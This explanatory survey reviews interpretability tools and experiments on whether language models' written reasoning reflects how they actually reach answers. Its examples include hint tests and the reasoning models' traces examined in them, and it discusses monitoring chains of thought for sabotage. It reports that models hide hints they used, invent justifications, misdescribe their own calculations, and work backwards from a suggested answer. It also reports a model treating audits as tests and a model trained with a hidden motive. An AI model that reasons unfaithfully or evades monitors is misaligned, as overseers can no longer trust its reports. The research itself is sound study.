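Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs the lookup step. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. Suppose one feature detected sums of 5 directly, so that its input was positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so those two inputs also add up to a positive total. At least one of them must therefore be positive, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. An intermediate feature for a particular pair of digits avoids this.

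The researchers then changed the features inside the original model. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made it answer 98 with confidence. The size estimate was still intact, but the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the size features for the two inputs weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit route.

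Lindsey and colleagues found that the same lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The publication year equals the volume number, which ends in 6, plus the year before the journal's first volume, which ends in 9, so it ends in 5. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

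The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, including an estimate of the sum's size in place of the carried 1. The reply was accurate in that the network does handle the last digits separately, but the researchers did not find the rest of the procedure it described.

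Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for addition developed because they improved its predictions. Training did not require the model's explanations to match how it adds.

### How much the graphs explain

The addition graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from that quarter. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, though follow-up tests take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph also covers only one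 output token, while the reply about the two bookkeepers might contain 150.

No single number measures the share of the computation left unexplained. The transcoder's reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7% on a normalised scale, but even a small error may include the part that determined the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also calculate a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of error nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Pruning it to 55 nodes, their default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and a 27-node graph, which is far easier to take in, scored 0.58.

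These scores take the attention patterns as given, which is a serious omission. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the model's choice to a feature that was active on the right option, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention step. A graph for "Applicant B" could easily fail in the same way, showing that the model copied the letter from the preferred CV but not why it preferred that CV. According to a later OpenAI paper on sparse networks, Kamath and colleagues have since made progress in tracing attention, but the results seldom form simple circuits because the computation is spread over many attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step.

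Error nodes can also leave a model's behavior unexplained. When the researchers sent a request for malware in scrambled spelling, error nodes accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, so they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

Even a complete graph would depend on correct labels. From text samples alone, the team at first labelled the 6 + 9 lookup feature as one that detects any sum ending in 5. They caught the mistake because addition can be checked exhaustively, which isn't possible for a feature labelled "professional competence". Labels also don't show how narrow the transcoder's features are. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

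Tests in the original model only roughly validate the graphs. One layer after a change to the activations, the transcoder version and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which groups of features mattered than for tracing the exact path between them.

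### Networks built to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that circuits made of learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the network's own mechanism. Working at OpenAI, they instead trained networks to be easier to interpret. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

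They trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

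A second circuit counts brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers therefore predicted an error that would be hard to guess from the outputs: in a very long list, the average would drop and the network would close a nested list with one bracket when it needed two. The network made this error, and long lists also caused it in dense networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the original examples.

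A sparse network is easier to read, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense network of similar ability. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day's work even though they had picked circuits that looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts still spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues conclude that it will be infeasible to build frontier models this way or to use the method to interpret existing ones fully. They suggest making readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the hope that larger models reuse the same circuit patterns.

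They also tried to connect a sparse network to an existing dense one by training translators between the two networks' activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

A small circuit for one task may contain weights that do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked for a description of each weight that holds across all text. They set one weight to zero, noted where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model propose rules for those places. For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance,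 and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to keep working on new text.

| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the test. But most of the working weights failed, even in tiny networks designed to be readable. A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

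### Putting activations into words

Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in English instead of trying to trace every step. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a model that takes saved activations in its prompt, along with a question about them, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned on questions with known answers.

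Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a passage of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activation in a paragraph instead of a list of feature strengths.

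Anthropic has used this method on much larger models than Claude 3.5 Haiku, including in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the descriptions contained signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% for problems in a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations. The descriptions also helped staff find the training data that had made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages.

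In a controlled trial, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. A human or automated auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data.

Auditors who had the descriptions succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors who had only other tools. That is a large improvement, but they still failed in most attempts.

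The descriptions are sometimes false. In one case the verbalizer's output included phrases about a white jacket that were not in the text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such errors does not fall as training continues. Anthropic responds by looking for themes that recur across many descriptions and seeking confirmation by other methods. Readers can check claims about the text against the transcript, but they have no equivalent way to check claims about motives.

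A description can also help rebuild an activation without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that both copies first learn from summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. A good summary of two CVs could greatly help the reconstructor rebuild the activation while revealing nothing about how the network compared the applicants.

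*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related finding that a system that sees only the conversation can pass the tests for these tools, and that the tools' output often reflects their own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. The same objection applies to Anthropic's figures on test awareness, since a verbalizer might label a scenario artificial simply because it looks artificial. The best evidence against it comes from experiments in which researchers train a secret into a model and never mention it in the conversation. Activation oracles have recovered such secrets, which a reader of the transcript could not have done.

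A failure to find something is harder to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information present in an activation and information the oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle's output gives no sign of an applicant's sex, the network may still have used that information.

### Whether partial tools are enough

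Some interpretability researchers argue that only internal states can give a comprehensive picture of what a model does. Longer reasoning traces would not close the gap, because each additional word comes from another pass through the model, and the trace does not record that computation. As a recent example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* describes an internal workspace in Claude with contents that do not appear in its output. This argument establishes that the missing information is in the model's internal states, but not that anyone can read it, and some researchers who make the argument doubt that current tools will be sufficient.

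Other researchers set a more modest goal. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by studying only a frontier model's narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that people learn about a model through extended conversation with it. They accept that this may sacrifice completeness and recommend inspecting the model directly in high-stakes cases where it might be deceptive.

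Researchers have answered some specific questions with partial tools. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and told it the answer a person had reached. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it, but the written steps presented the value as the result of a calculation. On an easier problem, involving the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps. The researchers could tell these cases apart without understanding the whole network, although they did know what to look for.

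Such tools are much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. In the bookkeeper example, if a graph showed that the applicants' names changed the ranking, and a test in the original model confirmed it, that would be strong evidence of a problem. A graph without the names would not rule out a problem, because they could have influenced the ranking through attention or an error node.

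Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would describe these models more accurately, but the descriptions would still be too long for anyone to follow.

### What a user can run

The owner of the bookkeeping firm cannot apply any of these methods to a closed model, because they all need its activations.

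Users can learn more from open-weight models. Anthropic has released its code for natural language autoencoders, several trained autoencoders, and an online demonstration. One of the downloads, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, is a verbalizer built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. With some technical help, the owner could give that model the two CVs and read descriptions of its activations. If the verbalizer wrote 300 tokens about each activation, covering all 500 tokens of the CVs at a single layer would produce 150,000 tokens of description, some of it invented. The descriptions would be about Qwen's ranking, which may have different causes from the closed model's even if both put applicant B first.

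## Experiments on whether written reasoning explains the answer

Researchers can test a reasoning trace without looking inside the network. They can add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. They can also cut short or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests, which used sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critical essay on this research, explains the logic. If the question affected the answer only through the written steps, similar steps should lead to similar answers. The answers differed, so the feature must have affected them in some other way.

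In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, by asking them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A, and another was made-up metadata that contained an answer. A more worrying hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer to use or ignore. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint.

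Averaged over all hint types, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included the claim of unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than traces that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers suspected that the models omitted hints because they made little use of their traces on these questions. They therefore trained Claude further on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers, in the hope that it would rely on its trace more and disclose more in it. The disclosure rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

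In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Many traces instead argued for the wrong answer. For example, on a question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, a hint pointed to fish, and the trace argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

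These experiments used multiple-choice quizzes with artificial hints and tested models from only two developers. Still, the owner of the bookkeeping firm could easily create a similar situation by pasting in an email in which a colleague says she prefers applicant B. Given these results, a trace that discusses only experience and qualifications would not show that the model had ignored the email.

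### How much the rate varies

Later results from open-weight models are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of them on 498 questions, adding six kinds of hint that all pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size did not explain the difference. Two models, each with 32 billion weights, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

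DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that the two studies' judges applied different criteria.

A companion paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got different faithfulness rates. A search for telltale words, such as "professor", gave 74.4%. A method that also sent traces without those words to a panel of three language models gave 82.6%. The Sonnet judge gave 69.7% under a stricter test, which required the trace to depend on the hint to reach its answer. The table gives the results from *Lie to Me* for five kinds of hint.

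| What the hint claimed | Sonnet judge | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

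The combined method, which can accept a trace for containing a telltale word, accepted almost every trace affected by the professor hint, but the Sonnet judge accepted little more than half. Presumably many traces mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as disclosure. The choice of method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Sonnet judge, with 68.3%. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and scoring method produced it.

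### What the final answer leaves out

Many users see only the final answer, which usually contains less than the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint and searched the traces and final answers separately for words related to it.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
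| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The gap varied between models. The words appeared only in the trace in 19.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's cases and 94.7% of Step-3.5-Flash's. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers contained any of the words.

Some of this gap arises because the final answer was a single letter in most cases from the models with the largest gaps, which leaves no room for reasons. The word search can also widen the gap because it includes ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer.

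In more serious cases, the answer gives reasons that the trace contradicts. On a question about infections in diabetic patients, R1's trace contained a good argument for option B, but the hint pointed to option D. The final answer defended D by claiming that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. That theory appeared nowhere in the trace. Young read more than 60 cases closely and describes such invented justifications as one of three patterns, but does not report how often they occurred.

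### Omission and falsehood

A trace can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it is a mistake to use hint tests to label incomplete traces unfaithful. In its experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the traces affected by hints didn't mention them. In one of the other tests on these traces, the researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so in those cases the trace had contributed to the answer.

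That result is compatible with the hint tests because it measures a different property. In Barez and colleagues' terms, a trace can be causally relevant without being complete, and the bookkeeping firm's owner would want it to be both.

The researchers also generated many traces for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If c of n generated traces mention it, the estimate is

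faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a hint from a professor, one of the models reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra traces hardly helped. The paper presents the increase as evidence that many omissions result from compression. But if each trace independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time. A user normally gets one trace, which would still have only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint.

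Even when the trace did not mention the hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the trace, because the hint changed the written steps and those steps changed the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how this might work. A trace involves many small choices, and hidden information can influence them one by one without leaving a logical gap for a reader to find.

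For example, an applicant's name might make the model slightly more likely to write that eleven years at small firms is narrow experience, and then that a certificate shows commitment. Each sentence would contribute to the ranking, and each would be defensible, so the owner could check every line and find no mistake. The same post argues that this kind of nudging cannot support complex scheming, and that hint tests therefore do little to weaken the case for monitoring traces for dangerous plans. That may be right, but a model can be biased in hiring without scheming.

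### Measuring what each step does

Lanham and colleagues (2023) began the other line of research by intervening on the trace itself. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text to see how far the answer depended on the trace. The dependence varied a great deal between tasks, and it also varied with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which set out to test whether the result holds for other models, a model with 13 billion weights depended on its trace more than both smaller and larger ones.

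Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the effect of individual steps. Their method borrows a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Let s be the prompt and everything the model has written so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s,a) is the same probability if it continues from s followed by a. The step's advantage is the difference:

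A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The researchers estimate these probabilities by having the model write 50 new completions from each point and counting how many end in the original answer.

One of their traces, for a competition geometry problem, contains two steps that read much alike. In the first, the model suggests that it may have made an error in setting up the problem and that it should check again. In the second, it suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first step left the probability of the final answer unchanged, so its advantage was about 0. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%:

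A(s,a) ≈ 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

Random variation makes small advantages hard to measure. When the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 50 completions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10 points. The researchers therefore look for lasting jumps across many neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with its thinking mode off. The share was lower with thinking mode on.

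A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose the model writes that applicant A has eleven years of experience, and would have written this in every completion. The step cannot raise the probability of the final ranking, because the probability before the step already accounts for it. But if the trace had contained "two years" instead, the ranking might have changed. Advantage identifies the steps that changed the probability of the outcome, but not every fact the outcome depends on.

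Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer over whole responses. For Qwen3-1.7B, this probability stayed above 50% from the first step to the last in 24% of responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. The increase came almost entirely from responses that would otherwise never have been likely to succeed, and seldom from responses that recovered partway through. The researchers conclude that thinking mode helps because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. This seems too strong, because each completion from the first step still includes the rest of the reasoning. A high starting probability shows that the model reliably reaches the right answer, but not that it could do so without writing out its reasoning.

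To test how a hint affects a trace, the researchers applied the same method to Qwen3-1.7B, using 100 personal disputes in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of traces contained a consequential step. In one example, the probability of the final verdict stayed near 100% throughout, so no step changed it, including any that mentioned the hint. A trace can therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the hint even though nothing in it affects the verdict.

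### Finding the steps that matter by reading

If a step's wording revealed its importance, a careful reader could find the consequential steps without running any completions. Du and colleagues tested this with language models as readers, scoring each on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Because the reference labels are noisy estimates, the researchers also predicted them from a separate half of the completions to calculate the best score any reader could expect.

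Untrained judges did better than chance, but the best of them scored only about a ninth of this ceiling on the main test. The researchers then trained other models for the task, using traces with known results. These models reached about half the ceiling on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% of it on responses that ended in a correct one.

The difference is clearest in the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5%. In wrong responses, 55–60% of these were consequential, which is close to the ceiling, compared with only 8–16% in correct responses. Part of the success on wrong responses may come from an easy cue, because a small model often produces its wrong answer abruptly at the end, and the line stating it is then the consequential step. The trained models mostly missed the steps at which a model discovers a correct solution, which are probably more interesting.

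These figures come from mathematics problems and small models, mainly with thinking mode off. The readers were also models, and researchers have studied human readers separately. Even so, models trained on thousands of labelled steps could not reliably tell from the text which steps had mattered. The owner, reading a page about two CVs, has neither that training nor any labels to check against.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

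Resampling measures whether the rest of a reasoning trace could still turn out differently. Researchers test whether a model needs the rest of its trace by stopping it partway and making it answer immediately.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined forced answering with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. They also had another language model read the trace so far and report whether it indicated an answer. If the probe and the forced answer are right long before the other model can find an answer in the trace, the trace doesn't show how settled the answer is.

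On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, this happened often. One question was what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence did not change during this.

On GPQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy over a trace. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on the harder GPQA questions. For gpt-oss-120b it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

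A reader can take phrases that suggest a change of mind as weak evidence that the answer was in doubt at some point, but cannot tell from them when it changed. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. Phrases marking reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals were less than half as common per step in these traces as in the others. But they did not reliably occur close to the moments when the probe's prediction shifted.

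In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning traces from three open-weight models after every sentence. They kept only traces that substantially improved on the model's immediate answer. Confidence usually jumped after a single sentence instead of building up gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. It often came after 13–23% of the trace in a Gemma model and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

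After the boundary, the traces still contained many expressions of doubt and repeated checks. To test whether these mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard mathematics problems. They either altered the text up to the boundary and asked for an answer there, or left that part intact and altered the text after it.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
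|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, and the result for light damage supports this. But when half the numbers were changed, 28% of answers changed even though the original derivation was still in the text, so what follows the boundary can still change a model's answer.

Boppana and colleagues attribute how much a model writes after settling on an answer to the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues attribute it to the model's family. The choice of traces may explain some of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could already answer without a trace, which removed many of the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

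Training is a plausible reason for the extra text. Boppana and colleagues note that rewarding correct answers favours steps that are relevant and mostly true, because these help the model reach them. It does not favour brevity or saying early that the answer is settled. If the ranking of the two bookkeepers is settled after a quarter of the page, the rest of the comparison may be sensible and still have played no part in the ranking.

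### Following a planted mistake

A stricter test is to insert an error into the written reasoning and see whether the model follows it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The error might be a changed number or a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. The model could then ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open-weight model, followed it.

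| Questions | Normal accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair because the school mathematics problems received altered numbers or operations, while the other sets received false statements. Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. False statements misled the model on only 6.5% of the school mathematics problems, while altered numbers misled it on 64.5% of the harder arithmetic problems. The difficulty of the task for that model mattered far more than the kind of error.

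On easy problems, the model often reached the right answer whatever the trace contained, which is evidence against treating the trace as the reason for the answer. On hard problems, the text did constrain the answer, including when the text was wrong. A person monitoring the trace might notice the error only after it had spread.

"Difficulty" here refers to how often the model gets such questions wrong, not how many steps they need. Within MMLU, the model followed errors on 7.5% of high-school psychology questions and 53.7% of global facts questions. Global facts seem to depend mostly on memory, so the high rate probably reflects uncertainty. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident false statement about it.

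Training also changes how often a model follows planted errors. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did so much less often. That makes it more accurate, but a given sentence in its trace also has less influence on the answer. Jia and Mu distinguish this influence from faithfulness. Their test shows whether the text affects what comes next, not whether it describes the computation inside the network.

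### Are traces more informative when the model needs them?

Critics of the hint tests point out that using a hint takes almost no reasoning. In a single pass through its layers, a network can register that a professor recommends answer A, without writing anything about it. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning.

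METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested that possibility. When METR showed models three of the original hints and asked for the answer with no reasoning trace, every model it tested could almost always give it. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were math problems with whole-number answers, and the model had failed each problem in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that it had almost certainly used the clue.

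METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model could not have worked out the clue without a reasoning trace. It found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps from the clue nor mentioned using one, and it was not certain even about those. Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, also in 2025. Du and colleagues summarise this conclusion by saying that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

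The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. If a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 × 2", a trace that shows those steps counts as faithful even if it falsely attributes the multiplication to a dream. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

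The false source may not matter much for monitoring. METR gave another model the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3% of the cases that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions. Those rates are impressive, but if only one response in a hundred used a clue, only about one in five of the detector's alarms would be correct, because it would also flag 3.8% of the honest solutions.

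Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This seems to conflict with METR's result, but Chen's team made the questions harder and left the hints as easy as before, whereas METR made the hints harder to use. A hard question with an easy hint may even encourage a model to skip the reasoning. A reader's chance of detecting a particular influence seems to depend on whether that influence requires written steps.

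That distinction limits how much the reply can reassure the owner of the bookkeeping firm. A model may well need a trace to plan covert sabotage, but it probably doesn't need one to prefer an applicant because of a name or an employment gap, since the network can take in either within a single pass. How far this extends depends on how much models can do without a trace, which researchers measure separately.

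### The trace as working memory

METR interprets its results by treating the trace as a scratch pad that helps the model with tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's description of its own reasoning. Levy and colleagues proposed a related view in 2025, describing the trace as an external store for the state of a computation.

This view explains much of the evidence. People write down an intermediate total because they will need it later, but they don't usually note why they trusted the figures or what they had already decided. A trace that serves the same purpose would include the steps for a complex clue but leave out a simple clue and any arithmetic that the network completes internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. The view explains less well why models write for pages after the answer is settled, since they don't seem to use those notes.

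Suppose the trace gives applicant A six points and applicant B seven, then ranks B first. If the trace works as memory, the ranking may depend on those two numbers. Someone who can edit the trace could test this by changing B's score to five, having the model continue, and checking whether A moves to first place. But a reader can't tell from the scores why the certificate earned the points it did, or whether the name at the top of the CV affected them.

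Many researchers still treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 presented the technique as a way to make models interpretable. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

Du and colleagues end with a problem that the memory view does not solve. Some steps do influence the answer, and users have good reason to want to know which ones. But readers will naturally take the words of highlighted steps at face value, and measuring a step's effect does not establish that its words describe what the network computed.

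## Measurements of reasoning that is never written down

METR found that reasoning traces were informative on tasks a model could not do without writing one. How reassuring this is depends on how many tasks require a trace. Researchers estimate this by making a model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and recording how hard a question it can still get right.

### Why long reasoning had to pass through text

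A network with 24 layers passes each token through those layers once. Suppose a task is a chain of lookups, each determined by the previous result, and each lookup takes one layer. The network can then complete at most 24 lookups before it has to produce a token. A longer prompt does not raise this limit, because attention can carry a result from an earlier token to a later one only into a higher layer, and there is no layer above the 24th.

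Writing a token gets around the limit, because the software feeds the token back in at the first layer. A trace of 100 tokens followed by a one-token answer takes 101 passes, which allows a chain of up to 2,424 lookups. A result can return from the top of the network to the bottom only through the written text.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer has to use its trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can usually read the trace because the model learned to write from human text. Planning sabotage while avoiding detection is probably difficult enough to require the trace, so a monitor that reads it has a chance of catching the sabotage.

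Some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning, while on others it only tends to do so. If the model does not need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety, because the network could have done other reasoning in its activations. Even on hard tasks, the model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. Some dangerous actions may also take little reasoning.

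Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. Heavy training on final answers does little to keep a model's reasoning in readable English. If developers also rewarded the trace for being short or inoffensive, it would become a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. Rewarding only the final answer for looking good can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both. A new architecture could also let a network complete more steps before it writes anything.

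### Making a model answer at once

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a test of OpenAI's Astra on 37 sets of tasks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. ("CoT" means chain of thought.) The model was prompted to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The main estimate comes from the 31 sets that require short answers.

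Each task comes with an estimate of how long it would take a person. A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a curve to the results after correcting for lucky guesses. The curve can be written as

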